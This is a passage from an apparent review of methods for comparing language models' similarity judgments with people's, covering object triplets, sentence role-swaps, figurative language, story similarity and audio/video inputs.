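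The first three rows measure how well 66 dimensions summarize each system's own choices, not how closely those choices match people's, so a model with orderly but inhuman judgments could do well on all three. Du and colleagues divide each accuracy by its ceiling and report that the dimensions reached 87.1% of the best possible accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 85.9% for Gemini. Guessing would achieve 33.3%, and subtracting that from both the accuracy and the ceiling before dividing gives about 74% for each model and 91% for people. The dimensions therefore captured less of the regularity in the models' choices than in people's.

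The last row does concern agreement with people. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. People also had dimensions for colours and shapes, such as white, red, tubular and spherical, which were largely missing from the models. The models divided some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock or headwear. Du and colleagues note that a missing dimension does not necessarily mean missing knowledge, because people may group vegetables and nuts under food.

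GPT-3.5 may lack colour dimensions simply because it never received the colours. A dictionary definition of an umbrella doesn't include the fact that the one in the photograph is red. Du and colleagues found that describing each image brought a language model's choices closer to people's, and descriptions also helped the models in Ogg and colleagues' study. Gemini's result is better evidence of a real difference, because Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

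The comparison covers only two models, both now several generations old. Cost limited the test of GPT-4 to 2,171 triplets, too few to fit its dimensions.

### What predicted agreement across 77 models

Comparing only two models cannot show which of their many differences accounts for a difference in alignment. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 models with published weights, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They selected 128 THINGS objects to vary in familiarity, size, animacy and whether the object is man-made. Each model read three object names and chose which of two was more similar to the third. The researchers built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human map as closely as possible. They used the share of variation it explained (R²) as the alignment score.

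Their human map came from the THINGS choices, in which people picked the odd one out among photographs, while the models compared words with a reference word. The researchers consider the two tasks equivalent, but any difference between seeing a picture and reading its name counts against every model.

The best single predictor of alignment was instruction tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In a regression that included all the traits and explained 78% of the variation in alignment, instruction tuning had a coefficient of 0.13, compared with between 0.04 and 0.05 each for wider internal layers and the ability to take in longer texts. Larger models and models trained on more text also tended to agree better with people (correlations of 0.45 and 0.33), but neither size nor amount of training text explained any further variation once the regression included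 the other traits.

Training on images as well as text made no difference by itself and predicted slightly lower alignment in the regression. Du and colleagues found a closer human match for Gemini, but the results do not conflict, because Gemini was given pictures during the test and Studdiford and colleagues used only words. Studdiford and colleagues also had few image-trained models and warn that their results for these are less reliable. The companies chose the models' traits, and no experimenter varied them one at a time, except in a small comparison of models saved at successive stages of training. In that comparison, alignment generally rose as instruction training progressed, though the final stage of reinforcement learning added little.

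Scores on ordinary benchmarks correlated moderately well with alignment. The correlation was 0.74 for BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 0.71 for MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and 0.68 for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. It was 0.61 for mathematics and only 0.36 for MUSR, which requires reasoning through long stories. Even BigBenchHard accounts for only about 55% (0.74 squared) of the variation in alignment.

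This relationship is closer than the one in image recognition, but the sample included very small models that did badly at everything, which tends to raise such correlations. Among models that all score highly on MMLU, their scores might predict alignment much less well.

### Failing to answer and failing to know

A model without instruction tuning may have human-like knowledge and still get a low alignment score, because it wasn't trained to answer questions and may give useless answers. To separate what models know from how well they answer, Linhardt and colleagues examined 32 small and mid-sized models in two ways. They asked the instruction-tuned models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and they checked in every model which of the two words had an embedding closer to that of the third.

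The human data came from an existing collection in which 1,322 people judged word triplets, with at least 17 judgments for each triplet. After dropping ties, the researchers had 2,539 triplets and scored each model by how often it matched the majority judgment. An average person matched the majority 82% of the time.

| Instruction-tuned model | Embeddings | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.44 |
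| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The smallest models' embeddings were almost as human-like as those of the largest, but the smallest models' answers were no better than chance. Size therefore seems to affect whether a model can use the information in its network. Each embedding score comes from the network's best layer, which was chosen on the same triplets, so the scores are slightly too high, but not by enough to explain a gap of 0.36.

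Instruction tuning raised the embedding scores of the Qwen 2.5 models from about 0.66 to 0.79, although Llama and several others gained little. The effect that Studdiford and colleagues found therefore probably comes partly from a change in the models' representations and partly from better answering, and a test based only on answers can't separate the two.

A model's choices can match human similarity judgments better than its embeddings do. Du and colleagues found that for a version of Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, similarities based on its choices correlated at 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for its embeddings. For Llama 3.1, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 for choices and 0.49 for embeddings.

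Matching the majority is also a coarse test. Where most people chose "meow" as closer to "cat", every model without instruction tuning chose "rat". When people were divided, the embeddings did not reliably place the two options at similar distances, and human agreement correlated with the models' relative distances at below 0.4. The word collection has the opposite strengths to THINGS. Its full list of 10,107 triplets includes 6,433 words, but people judged only a quarter of the triplets. By the earlier estimate, a 30-dimensional map of that many words would need about 2.4 million choices.

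### Descriptions in place of comparisons

Another way to reduce the number of responses needed is to have people describe each item instead of comparing pairs. The number of descriptions grows in proportion to the number of items rather than to its square. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) proposed calculating the similarity of two pictures from the similarity of their descriptions. On six sets of images, this method predicted human judgments better than earlier methods based on the images themselves.

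Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, tested the idea more broadly, using images, audio and video. They had human similarity ratings for every pair within sets of 100 or 120 items. They compared these ratings with three kinds of estimate:

- distances between embeddings from 611 existing networks that process images, sound or video directly
- distances calculated from people's written captions or one-word tags
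- a combination of the two

Combining the descriptions and the networks came closest to the human ratings for all three kinds of material, followed by the descriptions alone and then the networks alone. None matched the human ratings as closely as those ratings matched each other. The descriptions evidently miss something that people notice when comparing items, and the sights and sounds provide some of it.

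Rating every pair of 1,000 clips five times would take about 2.5 million judgments, while captioning each clip ten times takes 10,000 captions. Combining the captions with network embeddings requires only a few more human comparisons, to set how much weight each gets. But people had to write the captions, since estimates based on captions that a machine generated from the images were poor.

### Ratings made by a language model

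The cheapest substitute for human raters is a model. Simulated judgments are so easy to generate that *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* used 20 million triplet choices calculated from one network's activations, several times as many as people made for THINGS. Language models can also imitate human ratings well on average. In Trott's study, GPT-4's ratings on SimLex999 had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings. Researchers have extended the practice to emotional videos.

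Collecting similarity judgments from a model is fine when the researcher wants to study that model, as in the work of Du and of Studdiford. It becomes a problem when the researcher uses the model's ratings instead of human ratings as the standard for testing other models. The test is then circular, because a model can score well by resembling the model that produced the ratings, even where both differ from people.

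Random errors in the standard would be less harmful, because they would lower every model's score by the same proportion. Shared errors can change the ranking. Suppose the model-made standard correlates at a with people's judgments and the tested model correlates at t. If the parts of their ratings that don't follow people's correlate with each other at c, the score against the standard is

at + c√((1 − a²)(1 − t²))

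If a standard agrees with people at a = 0.86, a model that agrees with people at 0.70 and makes independent errors scores 0.60 against it. A second model agrees with people at only 0.60, but it comes from the same family as the standard and their errors are correlated at c = 0.5. It scores 0.72, well above the more human-like model.

Language models may share errors because they learn from similar text. If the standard were made from GPT-4's ratings, for example, a model that also overrated the similarity of opposites would score higher than one that judged them as people do. Estimates based on human captions carry a smaller risk of this kind if a language model calculates the distances between the captions.

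Human judgments can also be used to train the model being tested. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes adjusting a network's representations to fit the human choices from THINGS. New triplets of the same 1,854 objects would be a weak test of such a network. A stronger test would use objects that were not used in the adjustment.

### When a human-checked sample is enough

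A sample of human ratings can answer the circularity objection without a full matrix, if the tester uses it to check both the standard and the models. Confirming that the standard agrees with people at 0.86 isn't enough, because both models in the example were scored against a standard that good. The tester must also score each model directly against the human sample. If the models rank in the same order on that sample, shared errors have not changed the result.

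A modest sample of pairs can be enough. The 1,854 THINGS objects make 927 pairs in which no object appears twice, which avoids much of the dependence between pairs. Collecting ten ratings of each pair, at ten seconds per rating, would take about 26 hours. For a true correlation of 0.60, the 95% interval from 927 pairs would run from about 0.56 to 0.64, narrow enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.70.

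A purely random sample would consist mostly of unrelated pairs, such as a carrot and a church. The tester should therefore draw extra pairs from within categories, score them separately, and add pairs of any kind that models are known to misjudge. Alternatively, the tester could collect human ratings for items on which the models disagree. The sample supports the standard only for the kinds of item it includes. Marjieh and colleagues followed this logic when they checked their method on 100 clips from a collection of 1,000 before estimating similarities for the whole collection.

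A tester can't use an affordable sample to check a claim about small differences between particular concepts, because that requires human ratings of the exact pairs in question. Using the same model as both the standard and the system being tested is also of little use, because the score measures only how consistently the model repeats itself.

### More objects of the same kind

These methods make it practical to move from 67 objects to 1,854, which narrows the margin of error and reduces the influence of any single item, but the larger set still covers only objects. Hebart and colleagues built THINGS from about 40,000 English words and expressions with published concreteness ratings, and kept only nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5. They then manually removed places such as "garden", roles such as "doctor", relationships such as "father", actions such as "smack", times of day, and things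 that people hear but do not see, such as "music". Carlson's 67 words include a role, "chef", so the larger set is narrower in that respect.

The triplet method can be used with stimuli other than objects. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025) applied it and SPoSE to 768 one-second videos of human actions and found 28 dimensions, including interaction, sport and craft. THINGS consists of objects because its creators wanted a database of things that people can photograph and name.

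The naming requirement also limits how specialized the objects can be. Hebart and colleagues showed people a photograph for each of 3,228 candidate concepts and dropped 1,374 that too few people named as intended. For 706 of these, people gave a more general name, such as "bird" for a particular species. Dropping them made the names consistent but removed many of the distinctions that an expert would make but a novice would not.

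## Sentences and paragraphs as stimuli

A list of single words can't state that anything happened, however many objects it includes. It can show that a model relates dogs to hounds and biting to attacking, but not whether the model represents who bit whom. Sentences add that information, and they can also deny something, as in "the dog didn't bite the man", or carry a tone, so that "great shoes" may be praise or mockery. Paragraphs and stories add plots, characters and morals. These additions give people more to compare, but they also give a model more ways to match people's ratings for the wrong reason.

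### Shared words and shared meaning

Shared vocabulary is the most common wrong reason for two sentences to appear similar in meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but reverse who bites whom. "The hound attacked the boy" shares only the word "the" with the first sentence, yet both describe a dog hurting a person.

The table compares the other two sentences with "the dog bit the man" in three ways. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences, ignoring "the". The second measure compares the average of the word embeddings in each sentence. Word order doesn't affect an average, so the reversed sentence always scores a perfect 1. Role matching compares the actor, the action, and the one acted on in one sentence with their counterparts in the other.

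| Compared with "the dog bit the man" | Word overlap | Averaged embeddings | Role matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man bit the dog" | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| "The hound attacked the boy" | 0 | below 1 | 0.76 |

The role-matching scores use invented word similarities: 0.9 for dog and hound, 0.7 for bit and attacked, 0.7 for man and boy, and 0.2 for dog and man. The action has a weight of 3 and each participant has 2. The reversed sentence scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2)/7, or 0.54, and the hound sentence scores (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7)/7, or 0.76. Role matching is the only measure that puts the hound sentence closer than the reversed sentence.

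If most pairs in a stimulus set share both words and meaning or share neither, all three methods will agree with people reasonably well. A high alignment score on that set therefore can't show whether a model keeps track of roles.

### Pairs that separate overlap from meaning

Existing collections of rated sentence pairs have this weakness. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) tested averaged word embeddings on four of them and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.87 with human ratings. The correlations for OpenAI's sentence embeddings, which come from a network that processes the whole sentence in order, were only 0.09 to 0.24 higher.

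The researchers then wrote 2,800 new pairs of single-clause sentences. In 1,065 ordinary pairs, they varied how many sentence parts the two sentences shared. They designed the other 1,735 so that similarity in wording would not match similarity in meaning. Some of these pairs keep the core meaning but add details, so that a plane that crashed in the desert becomes a cargo plane that crashed in the rocky desert near an oasis at night. Others keep the words but swap the roles, so that the professor asks the student for help in one sentence and the student asks the professor in the other. The researchers kept the ratings of 501 people, who each rated 110 pairs from 1 to 7, giving about 20 ratings per pair.

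| System | Ordinary pairs | Pairs designed to separate words from meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SentBERT | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.652 | 0.647 |

SentBERT and DefSent are neural networks that produce sentence embeddings. VerbNet-CN, the researchers' own role-matching method, is the source of the weights in the dog example. The averaged embeddings score below zero because people tended to rate the swapped sentences as less similar than the sentences with added details, even though the swapped sentences share most of their words and the others share fewer.

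The negative score doesn't estimate how the method would do on ordinary English, since the researchers chose pairs on which they expected it to fail. VerbNet-CN also had help from a sentence template that suits it and from the researchers, who corrected some of its automatic role labels by hand. On ordinary pairs, VerbNet-CN did worse than all the neural networks. The comparison is still strong evidence that the OpenAI embeddings owed much of their success on ordinary pairs to vocabulary.

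It is weaker evidence about chat models, because nobody asked one to rate the pairs. In a side check, Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of the specialised program to label the roles in each sentence, and VerbNet-CN scored nearly the same (0.627 on the designed pairs). GPT-4 could evidently identify who did what to whom when asked, although OpenAI's embeddings reflected little of that information. As with single words, embeddings and answers can give different impressions of what a system can do.

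With fine-tuning, SentBERT could learn to match people's judgments on role swaps, but mostly when its training data included them. Its correlation with people's judgments reached 0.8 or more after it trained on a random part of the new set. When it trained only on ordinary pairs, its correlation on the designed pairs rose from 0.17 to about 0.4.

The human ratings, too, reflect wording as well as meaning. The instructions told people to consider the similarity of the individual words as well as the overall idea. Even sentences with four parts interchanged received an average rating of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a sentence from active to passive lowered the rating by about 0.1, although both versions describe the same event. A model that ignored wording would therefore agree somewhat less with people.

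Fodor and colleagues report a reliability of 0.953 and interpret it as very high agreement between individual raters, but the figure describes averages of about 20 ratings. The standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.50 for a single rater, almost the same as the median correlation between Carlson's raters of object words. Individual raters were therefore not noticeably more consistent with one another on sentences than on object words.

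### Negation

The new set leaves out explicit negation, which the researchers considered especially hard for embeddings to represent. Only 71 of its pairs describe opposite situations, all without words such as "not". Negation is probably a weak point for chat models too, since in Trott's study GPT-4 rated opposite verbs as much more similar than people did.

Adding negated sentences to a similarity test makes the ratings harder to interpret. Milajevs and Griffiths point out that people give low similarity scores both to words with nothing in common and to words with contrasting meanings. The same can happen with sentences. "The dog bit the man" contradicts "the dog didn't bite the man" and is unrelated to "interest rates rose", yet a rater could give both comparisons a 1. Another rater might give the contradictory pair a 6 because the topic is the same. A model could match the average rating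 for either pair without distinguishing contradiction from irrelevance. Asking separately whether both sentences could be true would distinguish the two cases.

### Tone and figurative language

Researchers can also measure tone by asking separate questions. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had students and models rate 240 short sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic, polite, literal or concerning. The sentences came from six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Each of the 211 students rated about 32 sentences, so each sentence had about 28 human raters.

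The researchers calculated two scores. To measure agreement in average ratings, they averaged the ratings for each question over all the sentences in a category and correlated the resulting 40 numbers with a model's. To compare similarity structure, they treated a sentence's 40 ratings as its position in a 40-dimensional space and applied RSA to the distances between sentences. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the prompt. The second version included instructions to stay within the scale and justify each rating in one sentence.

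| Model | Average ratings | Similarity structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.68–0.71 | 0.61–0.65 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.68–0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.19–0.49 |

For most of the models, agreement was closer in average ratings than in similarity structure. With the first prompt, however, Llama scored 0.31 for average ratings and 0.49 for similarity structure. Agreement was generally best for conventional and emotional sentences and worse for idioms, humour and slang.

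Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar outputs may come from different representations of language. The two scores can't show this, because both are calculated from the same ratings and neither uses the network's activations. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that averaging over a category hides differences between sentences. Suppose people rate three sarcastic sentences 9, 9 and 3 for mockery, and a model rates them 9, 3 and 9. Both average 7, but people group the first sentence with the second, while the model groups it with the third. Correlating the ratings sentence by sentence would make a fairer comparison with the distances.

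The size of the remaining disagreement is also uncertain, because the paper gives the agreement in similarity structure between two halves of the human sample as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's 0.64 would be about two-thirds of the human figure in the first case and about four-fifths in the second.

The full list of sentences raises doubts about the categories. The slang includes "hit the books" and "blows off some steam", which are much older than Gen Z. Half of the 240 sentences are altered versions that the researchers call non-sensible. Some of these are nonsense, such as "The drawer is in the fork", but others are ordinary statements, such as "Parallel lines will never meet." It is therefore hard to attribute a low score in one of these categories to slang or nonsense itself.

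The study also compared three Gemma models of 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size. But the models belong to successive generations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from other changes in training and design.

### Choosing sentences on which models disagree

More sentences of the same kind would make such scores more precise, but most of them might do little to show which model is more human-like. If two models rank sentences in the same order, human judgments of those sentences can't favour either model. Human judgments are most informative where the models disagree, because at least one model must then differ from people.

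Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, used this principle to build "controversial" sentence pairs, but tested judgments of likelihood instead of similarity. They showed 100 native English speakers two eight-word sentences at a time and asked which they would be more likely to encounter in the world. They compared these choices with the probabilities that nine models gave the sentences. The simplest model, a 2-gram, was a table of how often one word follows another. The most advanced were neural networks such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. All nine are far behind current models.

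The experiment had several kinds of pair:

- Random pairs came from comments on Reddit. The models tended to prefer the same sentence as one another, and their agreement with people did not differ significantly. Even the 2-gram did quite well.
- Natural controversial pairs also came from real text, but one model gave a high probability only to the first sentence and another only to the second. GPT-2 and RoBERTa now agreed with people best and the 2-gram worst. Six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling.
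- Synthetic controversial pairs came from a program that replaced words in a real sentence to lower its probability under one model without lowering it under another. These separated the models further, and the three weakest agreed with people much less often than chance.

In one pair of natural sentences, GPT-2 favoured "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" over "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, favoured the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

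The program's edits also exposed errors in the best models. The program changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", and ELECTRA assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. People systematically preferred the originals when the researchers paired them with altered sentences of this kind. Every model, including GPT-2, matched people's choices less often than chance on the pairs where it had assigned the altered sentence at least as high a probability as the original.

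The random pairs had made the models look equivalent when they were not. The same danger and remedy apply to similarity tests. The three sentences about biting form a controversial triplet, since averaged embeddings and role matching give different answers about which sentence is closer to "the dog bit the man". A tester could have two chat models judge thousands of sentence triplets and then collect human judgments only where the models' choices differ.

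A score on controversial items shows which model is closer to people on those items, but it greatly understates how often the models agree with people in general. It also misses errors that the models share, because two models that are wrong in the same way don't disagree. Golan and colleagues leave to future work the search for failures common to all models. To make a claim about overall agreement, the tester also needs a random sample.

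### Similar in what respect?

Human judgments can decide between competing models only if people are all answering the same question. With longer texts, they may often be answering different ones. Two stories can share a plot, a setting, a moral or a style, and people asked "how similar are they?" aren't told which of these counts. Psychologists and philosophers call these the respects in which things are similar.

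The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until someone specifies in what respect they are similar. Any two things share countless properties, so similarity alone can't explain why people group some things and not others. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner accepted that the respects vary, but argued that comparing two particular things helps to determine the respects in a systematic way. An alignment score for whole stories has no clear meaning on Goodman's view, but it can have one on the psychologists' view if people settle on much the same respects when they compare the same stories. Researchers can test this by measuring whether readers agree.

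*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, a shared task in which many teams compete by trying their systems on the same data. Each item is a judgment about which of two stories is more similar to a reference story. In one example from the instructions, the reference story is that Anna loses her purse and Dan finds and returns it. In story A, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In story B, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it with a magnet and returns it. The intended answer is B, because someone else returns the lost object. Someone comparing the objects would choose A, since a purse is more like a backpack than like a ring.

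The instructions list three aspects of a story: the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme. They tell annotators to ignore the concrete setting, but not how to weigh the three against each other. The stories are English plot summaries from Wikipedia, each four to eight sentences long, and the 12 annotators were experienced and fluent in English.

Two annotators agreed on which story was closer in 831 of 1,237 triplets (67%). Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. The annotators also ticked the aspects of the stories that had contributed significantly to each choice. Alpha for these was lower and close to chance, at 0.05 for theme, 0.07 for course of action and 0.11 for outcome. They ticked theme for almost every story (98.6%), which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

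Agreement was this low partly because the organizers kept only triplets on which two language models disagreed. Models generally did very well in the pilot, which did not have this filter. The 0.33 therefore applies to hard cases, and readers may well agree much more on ordinary triplets. That would support the view that comparing items often determines the respect in which people judge them similar, even without instructions.

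Readers may judge the similarity of stories by different criteria when nobody tells them which to use. In an earlier study by Fisseni and Löwe, which Hatzel and colleagues describe, people rated the similarity of Dutch folk tales and explained their ratings. Their reasons fell into categories such as character, genre, motifs and structure.

### How well systems matched the readers

The best of 44 systems in the direct-comparison part of the competition matched the human label on 78% of 400 test triplets. It took a majority vote among several answers from a language model, and for difficult cases it compared the course of action, outcome and theme separately. A simple prompt to GPT-4o-mini scored 67%, and word overlap scored 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shared vocabulary was therefore a much smaller problem here than in the ordinary sentence pairs. With 400 triplets, the margin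 of error on a score of 78% is about four points, so the second- and third-placed systems, at about 76% and 75%, may be as good as the first.

A perfect score was not realistic, because the organizers estimate that at most 89% of the final labels are right. They also estimate that each annotator has a 78% chance of giving the right answer, so two annotators will both be right 61% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time. When two annotators agree, they are therefore right about 92% of the time. When two disagreed, the organizers either dropped the triplet or added a third annotator.

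Hatzel and colleagues describe the best system as roughly on par with individual annotators because both scored 78%. But the annotators' score is their agreement with an ideal answer, while the system was compared with labels that are sometimes wrong. On the organizers' assumptions, a new annotator would match a label only when both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11, or about 72% of the time. The best system therefore appears to have predicted the labels better than another annotator would have.

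These estimates assume that every triplet has a right answer and that disagreement is error. If two readers disagree because one cares more about endings and the other about themes, neither has made a mistake. When the organizers re-examined the triplets that most systems got wrong, they found highly ambiguous stories and no clear annotation errors. Asking the same readers to judge the same triplets again some weeks later would help show whether they disagree because of error or because of different priorities. Readers who repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other probably weigh aspects of the stories differently.

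The way the organizers chose the triplets also affects the models' scores. If two models disagree on every triplet, exactly one of them matches the label each time, so the accuracies of those two sets of answers must average 50%, however good the models are. A model that helps to select the items also can't be compared fairly with other models on them. The organizers had used an embedding model, story-emb, to find candidate stories that it rated as very similar. It then scored 63%, lower than the 67% of the older model from which its developers had built it.

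The systems may also have relied on similarity in genre, a kind of similarity that nobody had named. The organizers checked whether each system's embeddings placed stories of the same genre close together. Systems that did this well also tended to match the human labels (a correlation of 0.67). Genre may have helped them choose the right story, or better systems may capture both genre and plot.

### Naming the respect, triplets and many ratings

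The most direct solution is to ask about a single respect, for example, "which story has the more similar ending?" Listing three respects and leaving their weights open, as in the shared task, only narrows the question. Hatzel and colleagues compare their result with a study by Ehrmanntraut and others, in which agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 depending on the dimension judged. People evidently agree much more easily on some respects than on others, and a tester can use the noise ceiling for each one to find out which. However, a narrow question doesn't show which respects people would have chosen for themselves, and the tester may want to compare that choice too.

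Hatzel and colleagues prefer triplets to ratings because people find it hard to apply the points of a scale consistently. A triplet doesn't name the respect in which to compare the stories, but it can suggest one, because people look for a difference between the two options. If both options have the same setting as the reference story and only one has the same ending, the ending will probably decide the answer. A tester can use this by building triplets in which two respects conflict, as the purse, backpack and ring do. People's choices then show which respect they weigh more, and a model's choices show whether it does the same.

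Rating each text on many dimensions, as in the figurative-language study, shows separately how texts are alike in each respect. The tester can see that a model agrees with people about politeness but not about sarcasm, which a single similarity rating would hide. However, combining the dimensions into one distance brings back the weighting problem. Straight-line distance gives every question the same weight, so a trait counts more if several questions cover it. At least five of the 40 questions concern hostility (whether the sentence is insulting, mocking, arrogant, demeaning or provocative). Two sentences that differ only by 4 points on each of these five are √(5 × 4²), or 8.9, apart, while two that differ only by 4 points on one other question are 4 apart. No question covers what the sentence is about or who did what to whom, so differences in either can have little effect on these distances.

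For stories, the strongest design would probably combine these methods by collecting separate ratings or triplets for each named respect and a smaller set of open comparisons. The tester could then estimate how much weight each respect has in people's open judgments and in the model's. Together, the two kinds of data would show whether a model agrees with people about every respect but combines them differently.

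### Reading time, order and earlier text

All of these designs take longer with sentences than with words, and much longer with stories. Participants in the study by Fodor and colleagues took an average of 24.6 minutes to rate 120 pairs, including attention checks, or about 12 seconds a pair. The median odd-one-out choice among THINGS photographs took 2.8 seconds. If a pair of paragraphs takes a minute, one person would need about 37 hours to rate all 2,211 pairs from 67 paragraphs. This is one reason Hatzel and colleagues used short summaries. The summaries leave out style and most details of character, so the test covers plots better than it covers stories as people read them.

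Rating texts on separate dimensions takes less reading time than comparing them in pairs, because a rater can read a text once and answer all the questions about it. In a full set of pairs, each of 67 paragraphs appears 66 times. Rating each paragraph on 40 questions takes 2,680 ratings, or about three hours, assuming 1,000 ratings an hour and half a minute to read each paragraph.

The order of the texts can also influence the answers. In the shared task, annotators chose the story in first position about 58% of the time. Everyone who judged a triplet saw its stories in the same order, so some of their agreement may reflect position instead of content. The organizers shuffled the stories before releasing them, which prevents a system from exploiting the bias but doesn't correct the labels. Showing each order to half of the annotators would have made it possible to separate the effects of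 position and content. The competing systems had no such preference overall, choosing the first story in an average of 191 of 400 triplets, although one team's system chose it only 86 times.

A sentence's meaning also depends on what came before it. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) measured this in early language models with a variant of RSA that compares a model with itself. They gave each model the words of a Harry Potter chapter with different amounts of preceding text. A high correlation between the resulting matrices means that the extra text made little difference. Text from more than about three sentences back hardly affected two models of an older design, but each additional sentence continued to change BERT's representations. These models are now only of historical interest, but the method would work on current models' embeddings.

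A tester could make a similar comparison with ratings by presenting "the dog bit the man" after a sentence in which the man breaks into a house, or after one in which he is feeding the dog. People would probably find the first version more similar to "the guard stopped the thief", and the tester could check whether a model's rating changes by as much. Bollepally and colleagues deliberately presented their sentences without context, which kept the conditions the same for people and models but left tone partly to guesswork. They made "I love your shoes. Great shoes." a non-sensible item in their sarcastic category by removing "What a surprise!", but it could easily be sarcastic after an argument about money.

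## Audio and video as stimuli

Raters can reread a sentence, but a sound or film clip is over once it has played, so they have to remember the first clip while judging the second. The last clip is freshest in memory, so the order can affect the answer. Clips also take longer to judge than photographs, since three three-second clips take nine seconds just to play.

A model doesn't have this problem, because a program can supply all the clips together. But depending on the system, the model may receive a few still frames, a compressed form of the soundtrack, or a transcript instead of the clips themselves. If its answers then differ from people's, the cause may be the input rather than what the model knows.

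### What counts as a fair comparison

People and models can receive very different input from the same recording. In *Intermediate acoustic-to-semantic representations link behavioral and neural responses to natural sounds*, Giordano, Esposito and colleagues (2023) used people's judgments of everyday sounds with a median length of 5.1 seconds, but the models that took sound as input received only the first two seconds. If a kettle started to whistle in the third second, listeners would hear it, but the whistle would be missing from the models' input.

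Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested models built for still images on three-second videos. They took seven evenly spaced frames from each video and averaged the activations. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a video of someone handing over a parcel would give the same result played backwards, when the person seems to take the parcel.

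A comparison is fair if people and the model answer the same question from the same information, unless the test is about the difference in information. A test of how well a product handles films can use whatever frames the product normally takes, but a test of what a model knows should give the model and people matching inputs. Ku and colleagues make a related point by distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour that a tester observes. A model's failure may reflect the wording of the question or the method of evaluation, which includes frame sampling.

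The tester can match the inputs by giving the model the whole clip or by giving people only what the model gets. Testing people on both the whole clip and the model's input is most informative. Suppose people who watch whole films agree with one another at 0.80, people who see only seven frames agree with the whole-film group at 0.60, and a model given the same seven frames agrees with the whole-film group at 0.55. Most of the model's shortfall then comes from seeing only the frames, so the right noise ceiling for the model is 0.60 rather than 0.80.

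Limited memory needs a different remedy, which is to let people replay the clips. In the data that Giordano and colleagues used, listeners could click an icon to hear a sound again. Without replay, forgetting affects the human judgments used as the standard, and a model can lose points for comparing the clips more accurately than people did.

### Pitch and other qualities from text alone

The mismatch is largest when people hear sounds and the model gets only text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) did this deliberately to find out how much information about the senses a system can extract from language. They liken the problem to using the texts left behind by an extinct alien species to work out how it perceived the world.

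The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt explained the rating scale, gave three example pairs with human ratings, and then specified two new stimuli in text, for example by giving the codes that computers use for two colours. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data. Timbre, the last quality in the table, is what makes a clarinet and a violin sound different when they play the same note at the same volume.

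| Quality | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The most striking result concerned pitch. The 25 tones were one semitone apart, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, and covered two octaves. Twelve semitones make an octave, which doubles the frequency. On the usual numerical scale, a tone of f hertz has the pitch

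p = 12 log2(f/440) + 69

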